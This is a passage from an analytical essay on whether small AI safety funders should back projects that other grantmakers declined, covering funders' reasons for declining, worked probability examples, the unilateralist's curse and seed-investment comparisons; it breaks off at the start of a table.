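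The draft's explanation for its result, that applicants with good projects are more willing to try again, could still apply to grants. If all 60 of the declined good projects in the example reapply but only half of the 720 bad ones do, the share of good projects among the reapplications is 14% instead of 7.7%. This happens only if applicants know roughly how good their projects are and applying takes enough effort to put some of them off, but a short online form will discourage few people.

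### Where grants differ from loans

Apart from funders' disagreement about which projects are worth funding, grants differ from loans in how much a success is worth. A lender that charges 10% interest and loses everything on a bad loan needs about ten good borrowers for every bad one to break even, even if its own money costs nothing. A funder for whom good projects are worth ten times its funding bar needs only one good project in ten grants to meet that bar on average. It can therefore be worth making grants from a pool with a failure rate that would ruin a lender.

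A bank can charge risky borrowers more to cover its losses. Shaffer expects that, over time, the safest borrowers will go to the strictest and cheapest banks and the riskiest to banks that charge more. A funder has no interest rate to raise. It can limit its losses on failures by making smaller grants or paying in stages, but this doesn't earn it more from successes. It also can't improve its applicant pool by charging less than other funders, although it can answer faster or impose fewer conditions.

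Lenders also find out who repays, so Carmichael could measure how informative a rejection was. A funder that does not follow up on the projects it declined cannot tell whether it accepts 70% of good projects or 40%. A second funder has even less information for estimating these rates.

Finally, Shaffer's borrowers are permanently good or bad, but an applicant can revise a project. Kotsenko pointed out that a proposal rejected for being weak has probably improved by the time another funder sees it. If revision turned a tenth of the 720 bad projects in the example into good ones, the share of good projects among those declined would rise from 7.7% to 17%. Revision helps less when the problem was the applicant's competence or honesty.

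### Rules for deferring to other funders

According to Zhang, other grantmakers may never have looked at an application, or they may have rejected it for bad reasons, good reasons, or reasons that do not matter to a new grantmaker. Zhang thought it was hard for the new grantmaker to know which was true.

The table applies the earlier assumptions to 1,000 projects. The first funder considers 30% of them, declines half of those for reasons irrelevant to the second funder, and judges the rest on merit. It funds 33 projects and leaves 967 unfunded. The example cannot distinguish good reasons for declining a project from bad ones, so every good project declined on merit counts as a mistake.

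| History | Unfunded projects | Good projects among them |
|---|---|---|
| The first funder never considered the project | 700 | 140 |
| It declined the project for reasons that do not matter to the second funder | 150 | 30 |
| It judged a good project to be bad | 9 | 9 |
| It correctly judged a bad project to be bad | 108 | 0 |

Of the unfunded projects, 18.5% are good, barely below the 20% for all projects. Fewer than 1% of the unfunded projects are good ones that the first funder misjudged, the history that most encourages a second funder. The first funder never considered most of the good unfunded projects. These numbers support Zhang's warning that it would be risky to assume every unfunded project is adversely selected.

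Dawn Drescher, commenting on the post, had heard of funders who reasoned that they should not fund a project within the LTFF's remit if the LTFF had not funded it, because "there's probably something wrong with it".

In the worked example, 80% of projects have something wrong with them. If the LTFF had considered 30% of projects, that figure would be only slightly higher, at 83%, among all the projects it didn't fund. The LTFF accepted applications from anyone, so it may have considered more. If it had considered 80%, an unfunded project would have an 11% chance of being good, rising to 46% if the second funder reviewed and approved it. Even then, the funders Drescher describes would be giving up projects worth funding if good projects were worth at least 2.2 times their bar.

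Michael Dickens, another commenter, suggested that funders should defer more in fields where most evaluators investigate independently, and do more of their own research where evaluators mostly defer to each other. The example supports this when a project has several declines. After three independent declines, a project that passed the second funder's usual review would have only a 6% chance of being good. If two of the three earlier funders had copied the first, the chance would be 37%, the same as after one decline.

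A second funder should give an earlier decline little weight if the first funder's review was careless, even if the first funder reached its verdict independently. Dickens also supposed that in equilibrium everyone would defer for some percentage of their decision-making, and that a funder should then defer by the same percentage. The example gives no reason for the two percentages to match, because the weight a decline deserves depends on how accurate both funders are.

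If everyone deferred because others were investigating, nobody would investigate. Kotsenko connected Dickens's suggestion to a 1980 paper by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz. They argued that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to gather, because nobody would then have a reason to pay for it. Banks can face a similar problem. *Screening, Bidding, and the Loan Market Tightness* presents a model in which adding banks worsens the winner's curse and can make each bank less likely to screen projects.

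Stein-Perlman recommends asking grantmakers or experts who might know more, while accepting that some of what they know may be secret. In the four-history example, a project has a 15% chance of being good if the first funder declined it and a 20% chance otherwise. If the first funder declined it on merit, the chance falls to 7.7%, but if the reason was irrelevant to the second funder, the chance is 20% again. A second funder should therefore ask why the first one declined, even if the applicant has already disclosed the decline.

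## Why funders decline projects

In a comment on Linch Zhang's post about adverse selection, Niki Kotsenko listed four reasons a funder might reject a project: the applicant is bad, the proposal is bad, the project doesn't suit the funder, or the funder has run out of money. Kotsenko asked what share of rejections each reason accounts for, but nobody in the thread answered. AI safety funders do not appear to have published such figures since. The evidence is mainly anonymised cases from the LTFF and public statements by Open Philanthropy's staff, main donor and critics.

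### Doubts about the work or the applicant

Zhang's post gives nine cases, most of them from the LTFF. Zhang changed some details and merged some cases to protect the applicants. In two of the cases, the fund managers did not know the applicant's field, so Zhang looked for someone who did. In the first, an academic sought funding for what the application called a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was a common one. In the second, the applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from an academic perspective that is rare among AI safety researchers. An acquaintance of Zhang's who worked in the same general discipline, but did not know the applicant's specialism, thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour.

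Each verdict relied heavily on one adviser, so a second funder who asked someone else might have heard a different opinion, particularly about the unusual perspective on AI safety. The academic's problem may be more serious than a lack of originality. In the comments, Zhang classed it as a matter of character, which for Zhang includes seriously misrepresenting one's work to funders.

Two other applicants had already received research grants from the LTFF. One had produced no results, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. The other had produced results, but the fund managers thought them too mediocre to justify another grant. Zhang guessed that mediocre results were the most common reason for rejection on the list.

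Another application was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from community members. After reading it carefully and discussing it, the fund managers could not tell how the work differed from capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

Sometimes the problem was the applicant. Zhang asked a grantmaker why it had rejected one applicant, and was told of serious problems with the project leader's professional competence in a sensitive field. After a fund manager heard rumours about another applicant, Zhang investigated and found enough concerns about integrity or character to recommend against a grant. Zhang's examples of such concerns include plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to people at work.

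Parts of one further applicant's history looked slightly worrying to Zhang. While Zhang was trying to find out more, another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. This is the only case on the list whose outcome Zhang reports, although other grantmakers or private donors went on to fund many of the listed projects. Following up on all of those would show how often the LTFF's doubts were justified.

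The list makes misconduct and incompetence look more common than they are, because Zhang chose cases that were interesting or relevant to possible harm. According to Zhang, the LTFF and other funders mostly reject projects because they don't expect the results to justify the cost. That decision depends on the project's merit, but also on what else the funder could do with the money. Another funder with a lower bar, or different views about which research matters, could reasonably support the same project.

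Asya Bergal described this kind of reasoning when answering questions about policy projects the fund had rejected. Bergal could not remember any that seemed to have a huge potential benefit. The proposals had not looked very good, so the likely benefit was small, and something about the person or project also posed a risk. Bergal would have liked a quantified risk analysis of every application, but the fund did not have the time.

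The choice of evaluator could also affect the result. Bergal thought Oliver Habryka was probably the fund manager most sceptical of policy work, and almost never made Habryka the main evaluator of a policy grant. Evaluators Bergal considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject a grant that Bergal thought would be really good, and sometimes missed something that made a grant look bad. These are one chair's impressions, but they suggest that a fair number of the LTFF's declines were mistakes.

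Austin Chen of Manifund gave an example from outside the LTFF in the comments on Zhang's post. Chen's earlier company, the prediction market Manifold, looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for a grant from the blogger Scott Alexander. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator turned Manifold down, but Alexander funded it.

### Declines that say little about quality

Open Philanthropy has declined many AI projects for reasons that had little to do with merit, according to Luke Muehlhauser (2024), whose team there worked on AI governance and policy. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that a decline "says nothing about why we declined" and that most outsiders' guesses about the reasons were wrong. Very often, he wrote, staff thought a project was good or important but believed another organisation should fund it, or had other priorities that quarter.

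Muehlhauser's "very often" could mean a third of declines or most of them. He also had a reason to be kind to rejected applicants, since many of them read the forum where his post appeared. A decline for an unknown reason still counts somewhat against a project, as in the worked example.

### Staff time

In 2023, Bergal argued against reading much into a lack of Open Philanthropy money because many of its grantmakers were "extremely capacity-constrained". Overstretched staff may never look at a project.

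A shortage of staff can also lead a funder to decline projects. In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, said its staff would always fund longtermist grants above a certain level. They would make grants just below that level only under certain conditions, one of which was that the investigation did not take too much time. Of two equally valuable projects just below the level, the one that needed more checking was therefore more likely to be declined. New organisations and applicants unknown to the funder's staff usually need more checking, and they are also the applicants that small funders exist to serve.

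Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has increased its output a lot since then. Its technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants worth $157 million in 2025, according to its annual letter. In the letter, it also announced plans to hire about 70 people across the whole organisation in 2026. Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams by November 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

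Staff time is still scarce. Muehlhauser (2026) estimated in May, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Hiring one fewer person would usually leave that money unspent for another year. At about $35,000 per grant, the LTFF's average in its busiest year, one person would have to make more than 850 grants to direct $30 million. Such a grantmaker has good reason to turn down small requests, however promising.

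In his post, Muehlhauser also announced a shift towards finding founders for new organisations, which takes more staff time per dollar than answering applications. To free up that time, Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals. People who would have applied to that call may now apply to a small funder without Coefficient Giving having made a decision on their project.

Scott Alexander doubted that staff time was the limit. He could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo. SFF moves millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work by temporary evaluators, who have included Alexander. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this process works, and that SFF should stop using it if it doesn't.

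Muehlhauser replied with four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still need money. The table adds what each reason would mean for another donor.

| Why the organisation still needs money | What another donor can infer |
|---|---|
| It wants more of its money to come from other donors | Coefficient Giving thinks well of it, and outside money may be especially useful |
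| It could use more money well, but the benefit falls below Coefficient Giving's bar | More money is worth giving only if the donor has a lower bar or disagrees about the benefit |
| It has found new uses for money since its last grant | Coefficient Giving has not yet assessed the new plans |
| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion | Coefficient Giving has not yet decided |

Only the below-the-bar case involves judging the value of extra money. But all four cases concern organisations that Coefficient Giving already knows and likes, so they provide little evidence about first-time applicants.

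Muehlhauser's reply also contained some evidence of adverse selection. Muehlhauser knew specific information that counted against some recipients of SFF's latest grants, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same choices. Muehlhauser did not say what the information was or how many grants it applied to. SFF's evaluators may also have known it and disagreed with Muehlhauser about its importance.

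Other commenters questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, estimated that there were about 50 full-time AI safety grantmakers for about 1,400 people working in the field, or one for every 28, and thought a grantmaker could handle more than that. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant comparison was with people who could work on AI safety if they were funded. Aaron Scher suggested that the real shortage might be of strong applicants.

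The disagreement matters to a small funder because the two kinds of shortage leave different projects unfunded. If Coefficient Giving lacks staff, the projects it has not funded should include many good ones that nobody there has examined. If it lacks strong applicants, most good projects already have money and those still unfunded are weaker. Muehlhauser's post supports both explanations, because he wrote that many important gaps remained for which Coefficient Giving had not received good applications.

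In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was hiring aggressively, but a month later its careers page listed no open roles, though it still accepted general expressions of interest.

### A moving funding bar

A funder can also decline a project it would have supported a year earlier. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments. The funders associated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, and shares in Meta, the source of much of Good Ventures' wealth, had fallen. The number of people seeking longtermist grants had also been growing.

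To set a new bar, Open Philanthropy's staff roughly ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by the FTX-linked funders. They then worked out how far down the list they could fund each year if the money had to last for decades. Karnofsky reported in January 2023 that about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants from those 18 months, by value, would clearly have met the new bar, or about 70% counting grants that qualified only under certain conditions. His best single estimate was 55%, and he stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants.

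The change affected a large share of grantees, but the projects it ruled out would have made up a smaller share of declines. In the worked example, the first funder accepted 220 of 1,000 projects and declined 780. If a higher bar let through only 55% of the 220, the funder would decline another 99. About one in nine declined projects would then have passed the old bar. Those projects would be much better than the average decline, because the funder had already judged them worth supporting. This is only a rough guide, because Karnofsky's percentages count dollars rather than projects.

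More money has since become available. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, Cari Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune. The bar may not be lower than in 2023, because the number of fundable projects has grown too. But a decline from early 2023 is poor evidence of whether the same project would be funded today, so a second funder should ask when the project was declined as well as why.

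In June 2026, Julian Hazell, who works on Muehlhauser's team, had the impression that AI safety grantmakers were investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. Recent rejections may therefore deserve less weight.

### Areas that Good Ventures left

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. By default, it would also not enter new fields in the near term. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in research on whether digital minds could have moral status, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Muehlhauser later confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though the boundaries were fuzzy.

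Applicants in these areas could lose their chance of a grant however good their work was. Moskovitz wrote at the time that he generally considered the areas valuable in expectation. But each also took energy and attention, and could cause stress or use up political influence, and he had less capacity for these demands than he had money. He added that the cuts fell on areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. Doubts about merit therefore played some part, at least for areas such as insect welfare, where he was not yet convinced that the work was a better use of money than helping farmed chickens or pigs.

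Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, gave a harsher account in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He thought Moskovitz became more worried about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be good and also obviously low in reputational risk. The low risk had to be obvious because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

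If Habryka is right, some declined projects were good and safe but would have taken too long to explain to the donor. A small funder that can talk to an applicant for an hour might benefit from looking for such projects. However, Lightcone is one of the organisations that the usual funders have avoided, and the hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send a guest but sent a written response.

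A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* objected that "reputation" oversimplified Moskovitz's reasons. The commenter thought he also felt morally responsible for what his money paid for and did not trust Open Philanthropy to make all of those judgements for him. Habryka thought that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline while disputing particular interpretations. The distinction matters to other donors because they can mostly ignore the risk of embarrassment to Moskovitz, but not a belief that the work might be bad.

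Good Ventures has since reopened some of these areas. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, as well as a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, mostly case by case. Moskovitz now gives through both SFF and Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Habryka announced in July 2026. A project outside Good Ventures' scope in 2024 may therefore be eligible for Moskovitz's money now, and if it is still unfunded, the original rejection no longer fully explains why.

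Other funders also turn down projects that their evaluators liked. During SFF's main round of 2026, the company that runs it did not carry out some of the evaluators' recommendations. Its chief executive blamed the process, which had caused confusion and delays. In October, SFF withdrew another recommendation after learning that the recipient had made public statements that SFF found objectionable. Manifund records both events. The evaluators had favourably reviewed the applicants whose recommendations were never carried out, but another funder would not guess this if it knew only that SFF gave them nothing.

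### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's recommendations

Open Philanthropy's staff recommended grants, and Good Ventures or another donor made them. A project the staff thought was good could therefore go unfunded. Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed in November 2024 about how often this happened.

In a reply to Muehlhauser's post, Habryka argued that outsiders used to be able to learn the views of Open Philanthropy's staff from its declines. Good Ventures had approved almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended, so if Open Philanthropy did not recommend a project, outsiders could roughly assume that most of its staff did not consider it better value than the grants they did recommend. Habryka thought this was no longer true by late 2024, because Open Philanthropy had become a middleman, and projects that Good Ventures did not want depended on a loose group of other donors with their own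 preferences.

Habryka believed that Good Ventures still accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Habryka also believed, with much less confidence, that most projects the staff liked but could not send to Good Ventures went unfunded, and would not have been very surprised if 60% of the projects referred to other donors got funding.

Muehlhauser replied that outsiders could never have made the assumption Habryka described. He said that even the staff working on AI disagreed a good deal about which grants to recommend, and that Open Philanthropy had never decided by majority vote. He also rejected the 95% figure, particularly for the AI governance and policy team. He said that team had consistently helped right-of-centre projects find money elsewhere and was short of strong projects of this kind. Habryka did not believe this, and thought Muehlhauser rarely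 had contact with most of the people who could do such work well.

Habryka disputed this history, replying that until late 2023 Open Philanthropy's own staff had said it was very unusual to reject a grant that most of them considered substantially more cost-effective than an average one.

The two accounts of the period before 2024 are partly compatible. Open Philanthropy could have funded nearly everything that most of its staff strongly favoured while declining many projects that only a few favoured. Under Muehlhauser's account, staff may have been divided over a project declined in that period, so the decline is weaker evidence than Habryka supposed. Both accounts support the same conclusion about later declines, because Muehlhauser agreed that a lot had changed and that some strong projects suited other donors better.

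Later figures suggest a share below 95%. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures' share was probably around 80%. The total had grown by more than 50% since 2024, and the amount from other donors had more than doubled. If the real numbers are close to these round ones, other donors supplied up to about 15% in 2024, and Good Ventures' share was nearer 85% than 95%.

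That does not settle the argument, because Habryka wanted to exclude money that other donors would have given anyway. Habryka offered to bet only that Good Ventures' share of the rest was above 90%, and accepted that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance and policy.

Habryka also expected a problem that would be harder to detect: the estimates of Open Philanthropy's staff would become less accurate wherever Good Ventures had strong opinions related to its reputation. Habryka's reasoning was that the staff needed to stay on good terms with Good Ventures, and that people who disagree with a partner for years tend either to fall out or to change their minds. If so, a small funder that asked the staff for their honest view of a project in such an area could get an answer that the donor's preferences had already shaped. Habryka gave no example of this happening.

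### Opportunities for other donors

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reported that its staff could typically offer other donors opportunities they believed were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the last and least valuable grants that Good Ventures makes. So the staff believed that some projects Good Ventures was not fully funding were much more cost-effective than some that it was.

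Coefficient Giving gave four reasons for other donors to fund AI safety. Some excellent projects fall outside Good Ventures' scope, such as certain conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy. Some organisations, especially in policy, need a wider range of donors. Outside donors can also correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. For instance, it had been slow to see that technical safety work was becoming more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting such work independently. Finally, the whole field was short of money, and philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change. The last is a reason to give to AI safety, but it does not explain why other donors' opportunities would be better than Good Ventures' own.

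Some grantees want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, which can raise the multiple even when no funder has declined the project. A dollar from another donor can then release about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Suppose a project achieves *v* times as much per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants. The two dollars together achieve 2*v*, but Good Ventures' dollar would have achieved 1 elsewhere, so the outside donor's contribution is worth 2*v* − 1. Counted this way, a multiple of two to five requires a project only 1.5 to three times as good as the marginal grant. Coefficient Giving did not publish its calculation, so it may have counted differently.

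Coefficient Giving's staff choose which projects to recommend, presumably the best they know, so the estimate does not apply to the average declined project. They also had a reason to make the projects sound attractive, since the article invited people giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. Even after a large discount for this, the estimate is strong evidence that Good Ventures leaves some very good projects with less money than they could use.

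Coefficient Giving does not seem to have updated the estimate since October 2025, and later changes could have raised or lowered it. If Good Ventures now funds work it previously avoided, fewer excellent projects remain for others. But if its larger budget has made its marginal grants less valuable, the remaining projects look better by comparison. In May 2026, Muehlhauser still described money from other donors as scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.

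A small funder can learn from whether Coefficient Giving has recommended a project to other donors. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that staff would refer a strong proposal to other donors if it did not suit Good Ventures, and that those donors declined most of the recommendations they received. A project can therefore have the staff's support but no funding. If staff evaluated a project, turned it down and recommended it to nobody, they more likely had doubts about its quality. That inference is weaker for a $30,000 request, which staff might not think worth taking to a major donor.

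## When funding a declined project does harm

A small funder that backs a project other funders have declined risks doing harm as well as wasting money. Even a small grant can do a lot of damage, because a few thousand dollars could be enough to get dangerous information published.

### How a grant can do harm

Work presented as safety research can make AI systems more powerful. A careless grantee can reveal information that helps someone build a weapon. A grant can also give money and standing to a person with a record of misconduct, which was the worry in Zhang's cases involving integrity. Even a competent group can do harm by crowding out a better one. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Scott Alexander describes talking to grantmakers who feared that a lobbying organisation they had funded, which looked excellent, was doing net harm by taking attention from more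 effective groups.

Funders often disagree about whether a project is harmful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a Manifund regrantor, gave $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI to pilot a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. Jesse Richardson of Manifund later reviewed the grant in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) and worried that the benchmark might speed up AI progress, because developers need good reward signals for training and new benchmarks can help supply them. The proposal was confidential and gave few details, so outsiders could not check this concern.

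Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, but not for this project. Richardson wondered whether those funders thought less of it than of Epoch's other work. Richardson was only guessing that they might have declined to fund it, and also acknowledged that people disagree about whether advancing AI capabilities is bad for the world.

In the worked example, a project that a second funder approved after one earlier decline was worth 3.7 times the funding bar on average, assuming good projects were worth ten times the bar and bad ones did no harm. If one in twenty of the bad projects does harm, the average grant still clears the bar as long as the damage from each harmful project is less than 85 times the good done by a grant of the same size at the bar. For approved projects that nobody has declined, the limit is 295 times, so an earlier decline lowers it by about 70%.

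### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project needs only one funder. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed situations in which any member of a group can act alone and the result affects everyone. One of their examples is wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

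The curse does not depend on anyone being selfish or biased. In the model, each of *N* people wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Each person's estimate of its value is the true value plus an independent random error. The average estimate tends to be about right, but the most optimistic person decides, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. The more people there are, the larger this overestimate becomes. If each person has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is:

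P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose each funder independently has a 10% chance of accepting a certain harmful project. If five funders consider it, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten funders, the chance rises to 65%, even though each funder is equally careful.

Manifund has had 22 regrantors in total. If all of them considered the same harmful project and each had a 10% chance of funding it, the chance that at least one funded it would be 90%. In practice, most regrantors never look at most projects, and Manifund can veto a grant. The *N* in the formula is the number of funders who seriously consider a project and could pay for enough of it to matter.

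The formula also assumes that funders make their mistakes independently. If all five always followed the same adviser, the chance of funding the harmful project would stay at 10%.

Several funders are also less likely than one to miss a good project. If each accepts a good project 70% of the time, one funder misses it 30% of the time, but all five miss it only 0.2% of the time when five consider it. This matters more for an unusual project whose merits most funders fail to see. If each funder has only a 20% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five funders and 89% with ten.

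Going from five funders to ten therefore adds 22 percentage points to the unusual project's chances and 24 points to the harmful project's, but almost nothing to those of the good project that most funders recognise. So the case for more independent funders depends on how common and valuable the unusual good projects are, compared with the harmful ones.

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This can be slow, and it may be dangerous if the evidence includes hazardous information. People may also still disagree after seeing the same facts.

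A funder can also guard against this harm without communicating with other funders. It can reason like a sensible bidder at an auction, who assumes that winning would mean having made the highest estimate and bids less to allow for this. The funder's grant decides whether a project happens only if nobody else would pay, so it should ask how good the project is likely to be if every other funder who looked at it said no. It should do this even when it does not know whether anyone else has looked.

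In one version of the model, true values and people's errors in estimating them vary equally widely around zero. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead on any positive estimate. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Funders do not have such tidy distributions, and they must guess how many others are considering a project, but they can still require a stronger case for projects open to many funders.

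The remaining remedy is to follow a group rule even when you disagree with the result. The group could hold a vote, or each member could imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly. Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting the tallest person decide, which removes the bias but depends entirely on that person's judgement.

The table compares three rules for five funders who judge independently. The percentages in the headings are each funder's chance of approving the project.

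| Who must approve | Harmful project (10%) | Good project most funders recognise (70%) | Good project most funders miss (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one funder | 41% | 99.8% | 67% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 84% | 6% |
| All five | 0.001% | 17% | 0.03% |

Funders who decide by majority vote almost never fund the harmful project and still fund most of the good projects that are easy to recognise. Majority voting also performs well in Bostrom and colleagues' model, because that model assumes errors are equally likely in either direction. But a majority almost always rejects the unusual good project, because most funders underestimate it. Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite bias, against funding, because the most pessimistic funder decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the UN Security Council.

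Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and that a rule of conformity like theirs might have prevented those advances. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that the successes of people who act alone may simply be more memorable than the failures. They also suggest that other pressures to conform may have been so strong in the past that the unilateralist's curse partly offset them.

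*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that those pressures, including punishment, group loyalty and the refusal of funding, still exist. It recommends arguing about specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule of deference. One commenter replied that the curse applies to effective altruism better than to many of the historical cases, because people in the movement have similar ideas of the common good. Galileo and the Church had different ideas of it, so their dispute was about more than an error in someone's estimate.

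The commenter's point applies to AI safety funders, who mostly want the same outcome but differ in their estimates. However, the post's advice is also practical for them. A mathematician asking for six months' salary usually has no obvious way to cause a disaster, so a funder loses little by funding one whom most other funders have declined. If the proposal is to publish a method for making models more capable, a funder should ask why others declined and give their view more weight.

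### Grants as seed investments

In the comments on Linch Zhang's post about adverse selection, Austin Chen of Manifund doubted that the problem deserved much of Manifund's effort. Chen asked whether longtermist funding was more like admitting students to Harvard or investing in very new companies. Harvard's prestige depends on the average quality of its students, so it needs to avoid bad choices. A seed investor can back 99 failures if the hundredth company is the next Facebook, so the serious mistake is to miss that company.

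Chen thought seed investing was the better comparison, but cautioned that impact is much harder to measure than a start-up's financial results and that a fund with few bad grants might find it easier to raise money.

Jeff Kaufman replied that a seed investor can lose only the money invested, while a longtermist grant can do far more damage. A funder might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or support someone with poor judgement about dangerous information.

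Chen had often heard this argument and accepted that the risk was real, but did not think it should weigh heavily. For Chen, the answer depended on how large and how common the best and worst outcomes were, and on whether extra screening would put off good applicants as well as bad ones. Chen gave two invented distributions for 100 projects:

| Distribution | Great successes | Harmful projects | Other projects | Total |
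|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 1 at +1000 | 4 at −100 | 95 at about 0 | +600 |
| Severe harm | 2 at +1000 | 3 at −1000 | 95 at about 0 | −1000 |

If the harm was mild, Chen thought that funding widely would do much better than trying to pick the top ten projects. Even if the chosen ten included no harmful projects, they would need to include the one great success more than 60% of the time to beat +600. If the harm was severe, Chen agreed that careful filtering mattered a lot. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often do not look especially good at the start.

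These totals are for a pool that nobody has screened, but the worry about adverse selection is about the projects left over after another funder has chosen. Suppose an earlier funder is as accurate as the one in the worked example, accepting 70% of great projects and 10% of harmful ones. The next table shows the expected total from different sets of grants.

| Which projects receive money | Mild harm | Severe harm |
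|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +600 | −1000 |
| Those the earlier funder accepts | +660 | +1100 |
| All those it declines | −60 | −2100 |
| Declined projects that an equally accurate second funder approves | +174 | +150 |

Even if the harm is mild, a funder that supported every project the earlier funder had declined would do slightly more harm than good. Reviewing the declined projects carefully makes the total positive in both cases, so a second funder does not have to avoid them altogether. But the average outcome for all projects does not justify funding the declined ones without review.

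Chen could object that no funder recognises 70% of great projects. If harm is mild and the earlier funder accepts only 20% of the great projects, the ones it declines are worth +440 in total, and funding them all is better than reviewing them again at the same accuracy. The declined projects break even if the funder accepts 64% of the great ones. If harm is severe, they total −1100 even when the funder accepts only 20%. Chen's case for funding widely therefore requires both that harms are fairly small and that other funders usually fail to spot the best projects.

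In August 2026 EA Funds adopted a version of Chen's approach for TAIF, promising funding that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". It called this approach, which relies on a few great successes, hits-based giving. By failure it meant wasted grants, not harmful ones, so the policy leaves open how much risk of harm TAIF will accept.

A small fund can also go a long time without backing a great success. At $25,000 per grant, TAIF's roughly $1 million in seed money would pay for 40 grants. If one project in a hundred is a great success and the fund chooses at random, it has only a 33% chance of backing at least one. Good judgement or more money would improve those odds.

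Avoiding every risky grant would have drawbacks too. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the LTFF's departing head wrote that a meaningful share of the grants they had been most excited about were legally complex or put the host charity's reputation at risk. They had gradually begun to limit which grants they would consider, to suit the charity. These risks were mostly to the charity rather than to the world, but a cautious funder could easily reject a project over either kind.

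### Projects funded after a decline

Few named projects are publicly known to have been declined by one funder and then supported by another. One is Manifold, a site for betting on future events. Y Combinator and a programme that Chen calls "EA Bahamas" both turned it down before Alexander's programme, ACX Grants, gave it $20,000 in seed funding.

By 2025, Manifold's users had created more than 150,000 markets. Its founders had also started several other projects, including Manifund and the forecasting conference Manifest. Astral Codex Ten lists Manifold among the programme's biggest successes, though Alexander doubted that a $20,000 grant was fully responsible for that success.

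Investors had once valued Manifold at $22 million, but it struggled to find revenue. In March 2025 the company told investors that it had closed the sweepstakes it had added to its play-money site, partly because too few people used them. It was down to three people and planned to earn money from a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments. Two of its co-founders have since started MNX, an exchange for trading AI-related assets, which raised $6.4 million in early funding, as Digital Today reported in 2026.

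Y Combinator may have been right that Manifold was a poor investment, even though Alexander was right to fund it. Much of what Alexander values about the grant, such as a new platform for charitable giving, would have earned Y Combinator little. The case is therefore a good example of a rejection that should not have deterred a funder with different aims, but it is weaker evidence that the earlier funders were wrong by their own criteria.

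Richardson's review covers six of Manifund's AI safety regrants, three that Richardson especially liked and three that seemed poorer fits for the programme. It does not report that another funder had declined any of the six outright before Manifund's regrantors stepped in. Three of them come fairly close:

| Project | Regrantors' support | Obstacle elsewhere | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
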